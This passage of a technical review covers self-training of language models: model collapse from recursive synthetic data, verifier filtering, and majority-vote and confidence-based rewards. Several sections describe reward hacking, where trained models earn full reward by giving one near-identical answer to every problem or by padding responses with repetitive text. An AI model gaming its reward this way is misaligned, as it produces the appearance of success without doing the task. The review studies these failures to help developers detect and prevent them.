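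The win rate doubled, but longer responses may explain part of the increase, as Yuan and colleagues acknowledge. In a blind test with 50 instructions, the researchers' judgments followed the same trend as GPT-4's. The model's judging improved more from human data than from self-training. The human-ranked examples raised agreement from 65.1% to 78.7%, and the two DPO rounds then added only three points. Math performance improved little on one test, and accuracy on GSM8K fell from 60.3% to 57.7% over the two rounds. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) also reports that existing self-rewarding methods perform poorly in mathematics.

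Yuan and colleagues stopped while the scores were still rising. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) ran one more round than they did, using an 8-billion-parameter model that graded its own responses. The model's length-adjusted win rate was 20.3% after the first round, 21.8% after the second and 16.9% after the third. The experiment reused the same prompts in every round, which may have contributed to the decline.

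Over successive rounds, responses can grow longer and grading can become more generous. In *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), responses trained without a length penalty were about three times as long as GPT-4's by the third round. *AIPO* (2024) also found that more rounds improved performance but made the length problem worse. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) trained the judge as well as the responses, and the average score rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 on a five-point scale in two rounds, leaving little room to distinguish a good response from a better one.

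### Why unfiltered text degrades

Without a filter, r equals 1 for every response, so the target for the next round is the current model. The model should not change on average, and only errors in sampling and fitting move it. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024) showed that these errors accumulate, and called the result model collapse. Rare content disappears first. Later the model's output narrows until it bears little resemblance to the original data. The term covers gradual losses as well as the sudden breakdowns that occur in reinforcement learning.

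A bell curve, or Gaussian, is enough to reproduce the effect. Draw n numbers from a Gaussian with variance 1, estimate its mean and variance from them, draw n new numbers from the estimated curve, and repeat. The maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance divides the sum of squared deviations by n. On average this gives only (n − 1)/n of the true variance, because the estimated mean lies closer to the sample than the true mean does. After k rounds,

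E[variance] = (1 − 1/n)^k

Dividing by n − 1 instead corrects this bias, and the expected variance then stays at 1 for ever. The variance in almost every individual run still shrinks to zero, because the random changes multiply. Suppose the variance rises or falls by half in each round with equal probability. The average factor is 1, but one rise and one fall together leave 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 of the original. A few runs with very large variances hold the average up while the typical run narrows. For n = 100, the figures are:

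| Rounds | Expected variance, dividing by n | Expected variance, dividing by n − 1 | Typical (median) variance, dividing by n − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 1 | 0.36 |
| 500 | 0.007 | 1 | 0.006 |

*Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) finds that the number of rounds before collapse grows roughly in proportion to n, the number of samples drawn in each round. It also gives a formula for how quickly a model that only counts word frequencies forgets a word. By this formula, a word that occurs once in the original text has about a 16% chance of surviving ten rounds, while one that occurs 100 times is almost certain to survive. If the datasets are large and the models fit them almost perfectly, collapse from sampling error alone would be very slow.

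Language models degrade faster because their fit to the training data is far from perfect. Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned a 125-million-parameter model on Wikipedia articles, had it write a continuation for each passage, and trained the next model on the continuations. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts real text better, rose from 20 to 28 when they kept none of the original text. It rose only slightly when each round included a random 10% of the original text. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about church architecture with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

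The theory assumes random sampling, as in the Gaussian example, but the experiment generated text with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuations. Beam search omits rare phrasings, so some of the narrowing came from the generation method. A penalty on repeated phrases did not solve the problem and roughly doubled the perplexity.

### Replacing the old data or adding to it

In the Gaussian example, each round discards the previous data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, asked what happens if the generated data join the original data instead. Their mathematical model is linear regression, which fits a weight to each of d input features. Every round adds random noise of variance σ² to the previous model's predictions for the same T inputs, and uses the results as new training targets. Beyond the unavoidable noise, the expected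 test error after n rounds is

Replace: σ²d / (T − d − 1) × n

Accumulate: σ²d / (T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

If new data replace the old, each round's noise adds the same amount to the squared error. If the data accumulate, round i supplies only 1/i of the training set, so its noise adds only 1/i² of that amount. The total never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times the error from one round of replacement. An intermediate scheme replaces the old data each round with a new set as large as the accumulated one would be. Its error grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds, slowly but without limit.

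| Rounds | Replace | Replace with a growing set | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

*Test error as a multiple of the first model's error.*

Experiments with language models gave the same ordering. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained models of 9 to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and started each round with a newly initialised model. Test loss rose from round to round when generated stories replaced the old ones, and stayed level or fell when they were added to the old ones. Replacing the old stories with a synthetic set that grew each round slowed the deterioration but did not stop it. Accumulating data worked less well for variational autoencoders, a type of image generator. Their test error still rose slowly, and details such as glasses disappeared from the generated faces.

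Few developers would discard all human text after one round, so the replacement experiments describe an extreme case. In the accumulation experiments, any bounded error counts as avoiding collapse, which is a generous standard. In the regression example, 100 rounds of accumulated synthetic data leave the error 63% above the first model's, whereas the same amount of new real data would reduce it to about a hundredth of the first model's or less. In the text experiments, the accumulating models also received more training steps, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the "real" stories.

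Dohmatob and colleagues use a stricter standard, under which a model must keep improving as its dataset grows. In their theory of "strong model collapse", which *Context Collapse* (2026) summarises, as little as 0.1% synthetic data can prevent this. *Position* (2025) replies that the error is unlikely to grow without limit if all the data accumulate, even when the human share falls towards zero. Both results can be true, since a model can stop improving without getting steadily worse. However, avoiding divergence is not enough for a developer who wants self-training to produce gains.

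Recent work has not settled how much real data is needed to prevent collapse. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) concludes that collapse is inevitable when training on synthetic data alone, and that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause it. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026) surveys earlier experiments and reports that mixing in or retaining human data prevents collapse only if the human share is large enough. The model in *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* predicts that generations of learners can instead settle on a stable, structured dataset. That model lacks the nonlinear operations of real language models, so the result may not carry over to them.

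### What a filter changes

In these theories, any departure from the original data counts as an error. STaR and ReST-EM deliberately change the distribution by removing wrong solutions, and this filtering adds information that the model's own samples lack. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues state the principle in a 2024 paper title, *Beyond Model Collapse: Scaling up with synthesized data requires verification*.

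Suppose an imperfect verifier accepts correct responses with probability a and wrong ones with probability b, and fine-tuning reproduces the accepted mixture exactly. By the update rule above, each round multiplies the ratio of correct to wrong responses by a/b. With a = 0.9 and b = 0.3, a model that starts at 50% correct reaches 75%, 90% and 96% after one, two and three rounds. If a = b, the verifier provides no information, and the ratio changes only through random error.

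That calculation assumes independent mistakes in every round, but real verifiers tend to accept the same wrong responses each time. Suppose 50% of responses are correct, 10% are wrong in a way that always passes, and the verifier rejects the other 40%. The first round raises accuracy to 83%, and further rounds leave it there because the verifier accepts every remaining response. Accuracy may then decline if the wrong responses are easier to learn. If the model judges its own responses, a and b can also change as it trains. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, warn that feedback becomes more vulnerable to correlated errors and exploitation as it depends less on independent evidence.

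Even a perfect verifier does not preserve variety. It checks only whether a solution is correct, so a rare correct method can disappear by chance, just as a rare word can. But a few rounds need not cause much loss. After ReST-EM, Singh and colleagues' largest model was more likely than the base model to produce at least one correct solution, for every number of attempts they tested.

### Restarting, keeping data and choosing the number of rounds

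Restarting from the base model in every round is the safer default when training on filtered solutions. Singh and colleagues found that restarting and continuing from the latest model gave similar accuracy on APPS, but restarting gave much better results on HumanEval, a programming test not used in training. Restarting discards damage to the weights unless the new data reproduce it. It does not remove errors from the data, so Gerstgrasser and colleagues' models deteriorated when newly generated data replaced the earlier data, even though each model was trained from scratch.

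Which original data to keep depends on the purpose of the loop. If the model should keep writing like its human sources, the evidence favours keeping all of the original text and adding generated text to it. Shumailov and colleagues limited the damage in one small model by keeping 10% of the original data, but there is no reason to treat that figure as a general threshold. For problem solving, the human-written problems and their answers matter more than the human solutions. ReST-EM used no human solutions for training and still outperformed fine-tuning on them, but the answer key supplied outside information in every round.

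For a fixed budget, several rounds usually work better than one large round, but two or three are often enough. A loop can continue much longer when each round makes new problems solvable and correct answers are hard to reach by accident, as in STaR's arithmetic runs. With a small problem set or a model that grades itself, the second or third round may already do harm. Shafayat and colleagues found that performance can also rise, peak and collapse in majority-vote training with continual updates. It is sensible to save the model after every round, test it on held-out problems and at least one related task outside the training set, and return to the best version when accuracy falls.

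## Deciding whether a model's own majority vote can serve as its reward

A majority vote needs no answer key and adds almost no computation to the rollouts that reinforcement learning already requires. It works as a reward only if the model's most frequent answer is usually right and remains so as training changes the model.

### The majority-vote algorithm

*TTRL* (2025) introduced test-time reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on the same questions it has to answer. Self-rewarded training (SRT), the majority-vote method of Shafayat and colleagues, uses the same reward but mostly applies it to a separate set of training problems. Each step uses 16 problems with 32 responses each, followed by one policy-gradient update. The program excludes responses without a readable answer from the vote and drops a problem if none of its responses has one.

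*Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that majority voting discards information. If a wrong answer gets 15 votes and the correct one gets 14, the correct answer receives a reward of zero, the same as an answer that appeared once.

### How an update changes the odds

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the long-run effect of training on a majority-vote reward. It uses the standard objective, the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from a reference model, but resets the reference to the current policy before every update. The penalty therefore limits the size of each update but not how far the policy can move over the whole of training.

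Let p be the current probability of the majority answer and q its probability after the update. The average reward is then q. The divergence is smallest if the update keeps the relative probabilities of all responses with the majority answer, and likewise of all the other responses. The quantity to maximise is therefore

q − β [ q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ]

Setting its derivative to zero gives

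q/(1 − q) = e^(1/β) · p/(1 − p)

A fully optimised update thus multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β), whether or not the answer is correct. Suppose β is 1.44, which doubles the odds, and the model initially gives one wrong answer 40% of the time, the correct answer 30% of the time, and various other answers the remaining 30%.

| Updates | Wrong majority answer | Correct answer | Chance that the correct answer appears in 32 rollouts |
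|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 30% | over 99.9% |
| 1 | 57% | 21% | over 99.9% |
| 2 | 73% | 14% | 99% |
| 3 | 84% | 8% | 93% |
| 4 | 91% | 4% | 75% |
| 8 | 99.4% | 0.3% | 9% |

When the majority answer is wrong, the correct answer never becomes less likely relative to the other losing answers, but the majority answer takes probability from all of them. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents this feedback as the way TTRL fails.

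Real runs use a much smaller β, or no penalty. With SRT's value of 0.001, the multiplier would be e^1000, and a single fully optimised update would make the winning answer practically certain. The process is slower in practice because the trainer takes only one or a few gradient steps before the next vote.

This matters for the theorem that He and colleagues draw from the derivation. It states that the majority answer's probability approaches 1 geometrically, with the remaining gap shrinking by a factor of e^(−1/β) per update. That rate belongs to the fully optimised update. Their proof models a real step as covering a fraction η of the distance to the optimum, and near the end the gap then shrinks by a factor of

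1 − η(1 − e^(−1/β))

If the optimum doubles the odds, this factor is 0.5 for a complete update and 0.995 for a step that covers 1% of the distance. Halving the gap takes one update in the first case and about 138 in the second. The proof assumes that every step covers at least some fixed fraction of the distance. The theorem's statement assumes only that the probability keeps rising, so the probability could still level off at, say, 60%.

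The theorem also assumes that the same answer wins every vote, and it treats each problem separately. A real network uses the same weights for all problems, so training on one problem can change the vote on another.

He et al. trained on four problems, one at a time, with 1,024 rollouts per step, and the results agree with the direction the theory predicts. The most common answer never changed. On one problem, its share rose from 13% at step 1 to 39% at step 10, 91% at step 20 and 99.8% at step 50. Its odds grew by about 18% per step up to step 10, 32% per step between steps 10 and 20, and 14% per step between steps 20 and 50, so no constant multiplier describes the whole run.

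### Wrong majorities and sampling variation

A pseudo-label can be wrong because the model's most probable answer is wrong, or because a small sample happened to favour a less probable answer. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* separates these errors for a question with two possible answers. Let ρ be the probability that a rollout is correct and m the number of votes. The probability that the sampled majority differs from the model's true majority is at most

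exp(−2m(ρ − ½)²)

If ρ is above one half, the probability of a wrong label is also at most this bound. If ρ is below one half, the label is right only when the sample misrepresents the model, so the probability of a wrong label is at least 1 minus the bound. The direct calculations in the last column of the table show that the bound is loose.

| Correct rollouts | Votes | Bound on the chance of a wrong label | Direct calculation |
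|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 65 | at most 27% | about 5% |
| 60% | 257 | at most 0.6% | under 0.1% |
| 40% | 65 | at least 73% | about 95% |
| 40% | 257 | at least 99.4% | over 99.9% |

Quadrupling the number of votes makes the majority label almost always correct when the model is right 60% of the time, and almost always wrong when the model is right 40% of the time.

Most mathematics problems have many possible answers, so an answer can win the vote without a majority. This often helps, because a correct answer with 30% of the votes wins if the other votes are split among many wrong answers, but a wrong answer can also win with a small share. Wu, Tan and colleagues observe in *Beyond Majority Voting* that correct solutions are often in the minority on complex reasoning tasks. Voting is therefore least reliable on hard problems, for which answer keys are also hardest to obtain.

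A developer needs a small labelled sample to estimate how many majority answers are wrong, because this can't be determined from the votes alone. If the developer checks the majority answers to 200 randomly chosen problems, the estimated share of wrong answers will usually be within seven percentage points of the true share. This check takes little work and can be done before training, although the share can change once training begins.

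More votes can make training collapse sooner. When He and colleagues trained on about 17,000 problems, runs with 32 rollouts per problem collapsed within 180 steps and runs with 16 collapsed within 220. Runs with eight or fewer lasted the full pass of about 270 steps. One likely reason is that with few votes, the winner on a closely divided problem changes from step to step and the updates partly cancel, whereas with many votes the same answer wins almost every time. That would also fit the steadier training with 64 rollouts in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, if most of the majority answers in that run were right.

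### How training rises and then collapses

Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an Alibaba model specialised for mathematics, on three collections of problems, using the model's own majority vote as the reward. On 12,000 problems from the MATH collection and 919 past questions from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), the best accuracy on separate tests was about the same as when training used true answers. On DAPO, a harder collection of 17,398 problems, accuracy at first rose as fast as with true answers, peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell. The peak was about twice the base model's accuracy and 75% of the final level reached with true answers.

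With 16 problems per step on DAPO, performance peaked before the model had trained on every problem once, so repetition does not explain the decline. On the easier MATH problems, a similar collapse appeared only after more than two passes through the dataset.

The collapse was sudden, with the vote reward and the KL divergence from the base model jumping just as accuracy began to fall. Afterwards, the model answered every problem with a nearly random string of tokens followed by almost the same final answer. Such responses still earn the full reward. Using labels from a frozen copy of the base model made training more stable, and training only on easy problems delayed the collapse.

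He and colleagues found the same rise and fall with a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on the same collection. Early on, the model matched or exceeded the results of training with true answers. They then varied four settings, one at a time, to see whether a better choice would prevent the collapse.

| Setting | Result |
|---|---|
| Sampling temperature, which controls how varied the rollouts are | 0.6 and 0.8 made the labels unstable, 1.2 delayed the decline but lowered the peak, and 1.0 was the best compromise |
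| Number of problems per update, from a batch of 64 | Collapse within 20 steps with one problem per update, and the most stable training with all 64 |
| KL penalty with a multiplier of 0.005 | Collapse about 40 steps later, with noisier training |
| Rollouts per problem | Earlier collapse with 16 or 32 than with eight or fewer |

Training collapses rapidly when each update uses one problem, which He and colleagues attribute to staleness. But this setting also means 64 updates per step, or 1,280 in the first 20 steps, so some of the difference may come from more training.

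Even with the most stable combination of settings, the model collapsed at around 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data. Tuning these settings therefore delayed collapse in one small model but did not prevent it. He et al. suggest that the limit is fundamental, which is a broader claim than the experiment supports.

### Rewarding confidence directly

A reward can also come from the model's token probabilities instead of a vote. This works even for tasks such as essay writing, where no program can count matching answers. He et al. compared four such rewards with majority voting, tuning the settings separately for each.

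| Reward | What earns a high reward | How training failed |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Giving the most frequent answer | Gradual decline |
| Self-certainty | Next-token predictions far from an even spread over the vocabulary | Gradual decline |
| Probability | A high product of the probabilities of all tokens in the response | Very short answers |
| Token-level entropy | Low average entropy of the next-token predictions | Repetitive text |
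| Trajectory-level entropy | A high average log-probability of the chosen tokens | Repetitive text |

The probability reward favours short responses because it multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens. If every token has a probability of 0.9, the product is 0.35 for a response of 10 tokens and 0.00003 for one of 100. Averaging the log-probabilities removes this penalty on length, but it lets the model raise its reward by adding predictable text. For example, if a response has 100 tokens with an average log-probability of −0.5, adding 900 tokens of repetition at −0.01 each raises the average to −0.06 without improving the answer.

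He and colleagues argue that all five rewards sharpen the model's existing preferences, although they prove this only for majority voting and sketch the argument for most of the others. Self-certainty was the least sensitive to training settings, but it brought little improvement. Its decline was gradual, but it can still end in collapse. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained several models for longer on 1,024 problems in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, and self-certainty led to collapse in every setting they tried.

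### Why small sets of prompts are more stable

Collapse depends strongly on the number of different training problems. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on sets of 32 to 16,384 problems, always for 600 steps with 32 problems per step. Training remained stable with 32 or 128 problems, while sets of 512 or more led to reward hacking. Repeating the runs on 32, 128 and 512 problems with three random seeds gave the same results.

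Training on the small sets stops producing updates because unanimous rollouts provide no learning signal. With 32 problems, the model soon reaches agreement on all of them, and most of the 600 steps change it little. A large set still has problems with divided votes, and each one pushes the model further towards agreement. The model benefits from giving the same answer to every problem only when many problems still have divided votes.

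The model's KL divergence from the original fits this explanation. After 600 steps, it was 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice as high with 512. He et al. suggest that training on a small set changes the model's behaviour mainly on those problems, while training on a large set changes it more generally.

One test of majority-vote rewards used 32 problems on which the original model's majority answer was wrong. During the first few training steps, only one or two votes matched the true answer, and after step 100 none did. Even so, accuracy on two separate mathematics competitions rose and the model did not collapse.

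That result is less reassuring for test-time training, where the training problems are the ones the user wants solved. Keeping the training set small protected the model's general ability, but the model still became certain of wrong answers to all 32 problems.

Test-time training usually uses small sets of questions, which helps explain its good results. *TTRL* reports accuracy close to that of training on the same test questions with their true answers. When He and colleagues trained on the 40 questions of a 2023 competition, accuracy rose and then levelled off, both on those questions and on the 30 questions of AIME 2024. Shafayat and colleagues also saw no collapse on AIME 2024. For nearly every question, the model ended up giving the same answer in every sample, but its accuracy remained high. Its majority vote after training was only slightly more accurate than the base model's.

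Training on a small set does not always prevent collapse. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* applied TTRL to five models and six test sets, and three of the 30 runs collapsed. Two of these were on the 30 questions of AIME 2025, with models that initially answered 0.8% and 0.3% of them correctly. On a larger set of 1,351 mathematics questions, a 1.5-billion-parameter model did not count as collapsed, but its accuracy fell from 39.5% to 10.9%. These runs lasted for many passes, 240 on AIME 2025, and the reported accuracies are final rather than best. Test-time training is safer than training on a large collection when the model can already solve a fair share of the questions.

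### Which models can learn from their own votes

*You Need Reasoning to Learn Reasoning* (Roy, Hajimirsadeghi and colleagues, 2025) compared four sizes of Alibaba's general-purpose Qwen2.5 model under the same training conditions. The table shows accuracy on MATH-500, a test of 500 competition problems.

| Parameters | Before training | Majority-vote reward | Verified reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 23.4% | 0.0% | 33.8% |
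| 1.5 billion | 3.8% | 53.6% | 57.4% |
| 3 billion | 54.2% | 63.8% | 64.4% |
| 7 billion | 58.2% | 73.6% | 73.8% |

For the two largest models, majority voting worked almost as well as using the true answers. The smallest model's accuracy fell to zero. Early in training, its rollouts often contained no correct answer, so every possible pseudo-label was wrong. Harder training problems made this worse. The smallest model came close to collapse when trained on the four easiest of five difficulty levels, but its accuracy was much better when it trained on only the two easiest.

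The 1.5-billion-parameter model's 50-point gain on MATH-500 likely overstates how much its mathematical ability improved. Before training, the model scored 3.8% on MATH-500 but 55% on the school problems of GSM8K, so the low MATH-500 score probably reflects answers in the wrong format rather than an inability to do mathematics.

Whether majority voting works as a reward depends on the subject as well as the model. Rahman and colleagues used only problems that the model solved in some but not all of 16 attempts. With majority voting, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B improved in both mathematics and science. The larger but less specialised Qwen2.5-3B improved on science questions at first but collapsed after 500 steps, converging on a single output. Meta's Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct did not learn successfully from its votes in either subject.

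The difference between Qwen and Llama seems to come from their earlier training rather than their architecture. Rahman and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of the same Llama model on worked reasoning for 43,500 mathematics problems, and using its majority vote as the reward then produced modest gains. The gains were larger when they trained the model on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text before fine-tuning it. Fine-tuning on final solutions to the same problems, without the reasoning, did not help the model learn from its votes, even when it had already been trained on the mathematical text.

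He and colleagues also found that earlier fine-tuning could delay collapse or prevent it for the length of a run. They tracked this with reward accuracy, the share of rollouts that get the same reward from the majority vote as they would from the true answer. In the earlier arithmetic example, with answers of 408 (correct), 398, 398 and 418, only 418 gets the right reward, so reward accuracy is 25%. If all four answers were 398, it would be zero.

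Reward accuracy fell to nearly zero by step 200 for Qwen2.5-1.5B but stayed above 80% for a related model fine-tuned on reasoning. Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40, and a fine-tuned version improved before also collapsing. Larger models did not last longer. Qwen3-1.7B-Base stayed stable much longer than the 4-billion-parameter version, and a 3-billion-parameter Llama variant outlasted its 8-billion-parameter counterpart by about 40 steps. A developer therefore cannot choose a model for self-training by size alone.

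### The Model Collapse Step

He et al. use these differences as the basis for an advance test. They train a model on its own votes with settings that make it collapse quickly, and record the first step at which reward accuracy falls below 1%, which they call the Model Collapse Step. At that point, nearly all rollouts agree on a wrong answer to nearly every problem.

The test covered seven models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families. The models collapsed after 14, 19, 22, 112, 128, 172 and 195 steps. Models that lasted longer also gained more from ordinary reinforcement learning with true answers. The test predicted these gains better than a common alternative, which compares accuracy on a single attempt with the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts. It used an estimated 1.19 billion tokens for all seven models, compared with 6.66 billion for the full training runs.

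The method has two weaknesses. First, He et al. describe it as needing no true answers, but although training uses only votes, calculating reward accuracy requires an answer key for at least a sample of the problems. Second, the seven results fall into two clearly separate groups, one at 14 to 22 steps and the other at 112 to 195, so the test may be good at rejecting unsuitable models without being precise enough to choose between two promising ones.

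### Where the early gains come from

A model may have learned less than its accuracy suggests, even if training stops before it collapses. In 2025, Rulin Shao and colleagues showed that Qwen2.5-Math models became much more accurate when trained with random or wrong rewards, a result that *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) builds on. An improvement under majority voting therefore does not prove that the votes carried useful information.

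One explanation is that the models had already seen the test problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes unreliable results in this field to such contamination, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* argues that training with false rewards can switch a model from reasoning to recalling memorised answers.

Another explanation is that random rewards change the model's entropy. A random reward is independent of the response, so the plain policy gradient averages to zero. Clipping blocks some updates, and the rest may not cancel out. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), which used training data it describes as uncontaminated, describes the effect of random rewards with clipping as mainly a change in entropy. It adds that low entropy can mean a confident but poor solution.

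Sharpening can raise accuracy without teaching the model to solve anything new. Suppose the model's majority answer is correct on 60% of problems, but each rollout is correct only 40% of the time on average. If training makes the model always give its majority answer, its accuracy per rollout rises to 60%. Taking a majority vote over several answers from the original model would have given the same accuracy.

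He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of 25 problems, using trajectory-level entropy as the reward. Training changed whether the model's most likely response was correct on only three problems. The response went from wrong to right on two and from right to wrong on one.

Training on one problem can also change the answer to another. He and colleagues also trained on six problems, one at a time, for which the most confident response was usually wrong. The model's answers to two problems outside the training set still changed from wrong to right. These were the same two problems that direct training had corrected earlier, so the model's confident responses to them were already mostly right. The result shows that sharpening spreads between problems, but it is weaker evidence that a model can learn new mathematics from wrong labels.

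The best evidence that training on the majority vote does more than sharpen a model's existing answers is that trained models can outperform their own original vote. He et al. applied TTRL to two Qwen2.5-Math models on AIME 2024. After training, single responses from the smaller model were 48.9% accurate, compared with 37.3% for a vote of 1,024 responses before training. For the larger model, the figures were 68.1% and 50.8%. Sharpening each problem separately could not produce these gains, so training must have changed some of the majority answers. However, AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, and it took place before Alibaba released the models, so they may have memorised some of the answers.

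The net change in accuracy also obscures losses on individual problems. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, a Llama model trained on MATH-500 solved some problems that its original vote had missed, but only about 90% of those the vote had got right. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that most gains came from problems the model could already solve, and that more problems went from right to wrong than the model truly learned. The damage was irreversible once a wrong answer had won the vote.

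A developer can separate these explanations with a few comparisons. The original model's majority vote shows how much sharpening alone could achieve, and runs with random rewards or deliberately wrong labels show how much the model improves without useful information from the reward. Fine-tuning only on the answer format controls for gains that come from better formatting. Testing on problems written after the model's release rules out memorised answers, and repeating the experiment with a second model family helps check whether the results are specific to Qwen.

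## Making pseudo-labels more reliable

Developers without an answer key can still change how a model's votes become labels. They can take the votes from a model that changes more slowly than the one being trained, or from two wordings of the same question, and they can leave out or give less weight to the votes that look least trustworthy. Most of these methods delayed collapse in at least some experiments, but few remove its main cause, which is that a model trained on its own current votes can earn the full reward by giving the same answer to every question.

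Suppose a model gives eight responses to a question, of which four end in A, three in B and one in C. Plain majority voting makes A the pseudo-label, so the group-centred advantage is +0.5 for each A response and −0.5 for each of the others. But if these shares match the model's true probabilities, a new set of eight responses would put B ahead of A about 28% of the time and tie them about 15% of the time.

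### Labels from a slower model

The simplest remedy is to stop updating the labels. Shafayat and colleagues used majority votes from the original Qwen2.5-Math-7B as labels for the whole run. Accuracy was comparable to that of self-rewarded training (SRT), which takes a new vote at every step, and training was much more stable.

Stored labels differ from question to question, so giving the same answer to every question no longer earns the full reward. But the labels never improve. In the example, A remains the label even if the model later learns enough from other questions to prefer B.

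*RESTRAIN* (Yu, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested stored labels on two other models, using about 14,000 problems from the DAPO collection. Storing the labels closed only a small part of the accuracy gap between plain voting and true answers. Across six mathematics and science tests, Qwen3-4B-Base averaged about 43% with stored labels, 42.2% with plain voting and 51.4% with true answers. OctoThinker Hybrid-8B-Base, a model derived from Llama, averaged 32.8%, 30.6% and 39.6% respectively.

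A moving-average teacher, as in Mean Teacher, lets the labels improve slowly. *Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach in a method called Co-rewarding-II. At each step, the teacher and the student each generate eight responses to every question, and the teacher's majority answer becomes the label for the student's responses. Generating the teacher's responses roughly doubles the amount of sampling. The table shows results from the same DAPO problems, averaged over four mathematics tests.

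| Model | Plain voting | Frozen teacher | Moving-average teacher | True answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 57.9% | 58.5% | 61.3% | 65.0% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 46.9% | not tested | 58.1% | 60.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 35.0% | 36.9% | 39.0% | 40.7% |

Zhang and colleagues also tracked the share of pseudo-labels that matched the true answers. With plain voting, this share rose briefly and then fell almost to zero. With a frozen teacher it stayed nearly flat, and with the moving-average teacher it rose throughout the run. The rise suggests that what the student learned from some questions eventually corrected the teacher's answers to others.

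The runs lasted only 300 to 330 steps, which is short for a teacher that changes this slowly. The share of the old teacher kept at each update, α, rises from 0.99 to 0.9999. On the published schedule, about 23% of the teacher's weights would still come from the original model after 300 steps, and the teacher would move only about 4% of the way towards the student in the last quarter of the run. By then it is close to a frozen teacher taken from a partly trained model. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about a teacher that follows its student for thousands of steps and has time to acquire the student's consistent errors.

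The slower teacher also did not improve scores in a small test-time experiment on 83 questions from the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC). After training on these questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 43.2% with the teacher and 43.7% with plain voting. Qwen3-8B-Base scored 48.6% and 50.9%, respectively.

### A second wording of the question

Another approach checks whether the model's answer stays the same when the question is reworded. For Co-rewarding-I, Zhang and colleagues used a larger model, Qwen3-32B, to rewrite each question with different words and a different real-world setting but the same mathematics. The model being trained answers both versions, and the majority answer to each version becomes the label for the other.

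On 7,500 problems from the MATH collection, this raised the average over the same four tests from 58.6% to 60.3% for Qwen3-8B-Base and from 38.8% to 40.9% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Much of the gain came from having more questions, since plain voting on both wordings, with no exchange of labels, reached 59.8% and 40.0%.

Co-rewarding-I collapsed on the DAPO problems. Even when labels are exchanged between the two versions of each question, a model that answers 0 to everything is still rewarded for agreeing with itself. In an example of this behavior from plain voting, the model correctly worked out the answer to a fraction problem, 142, but then gave 0 as its final answer.

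Combining the paraphrases with the moving-average teacher prevented the collapse but worked little better than the teacher alone. The three models in the table above scored 61.3%, 58.4% and 38.9% with the combination, all within 0.3 points of their scores with only the teacher.

Exchanged labels can also conflict on a single question. Suppose the paraphrase of the 4–3–1 question gets five votes for a new answer D, two for B and one for A. The original question is then labeled D, which none of its eight responses gave, so every reward is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. The paraphrase is labeled A, so the update rewards the one response that answered A and makes B less probable.

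*Self-Harmony* avoids this by choosing one label for both versions. In this method, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) score each answer by the harmonic mean of its vote shares:

score(a) = 2 · p₀(a) · p₁(a) / (p₀(a) + p₁(a))

Here p₀ is the answer's share of the votes on the original question and p₁ is its share on the paraphrase. The harmonic mean is low if either share is low, and zero if the answer appears for only one version of the question.

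| Answer | Votes, original | Votes, paraphrase | Total | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | 5 | 0.20 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 5 | 0.30 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

Pooling the votes produces a three-way tie, but the harmonic mean selects B, which came second on both versions. Selecting B is right only if consistency across versions indicates correctness. Wang and colleagues derive the rule by assuming that the correct answer keeps about the same probability under any faithful rewording, while the probabilities of wrong answers vary. They found that models repeat correct answers across wordings more often than wrong ones, but a model with a misconception about the underlying mathematics can repeat a wrong answer just as consistently.

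In *Self-Harmony*, the model being trained writes its own paraphrases, so the method needs no larger model. The paraphrase and its solution earn a reward only if the final answer matches the chosen label. This could push the model towards paraphrases that make agreement easy, although another reward term is meant to keep them different from the original.

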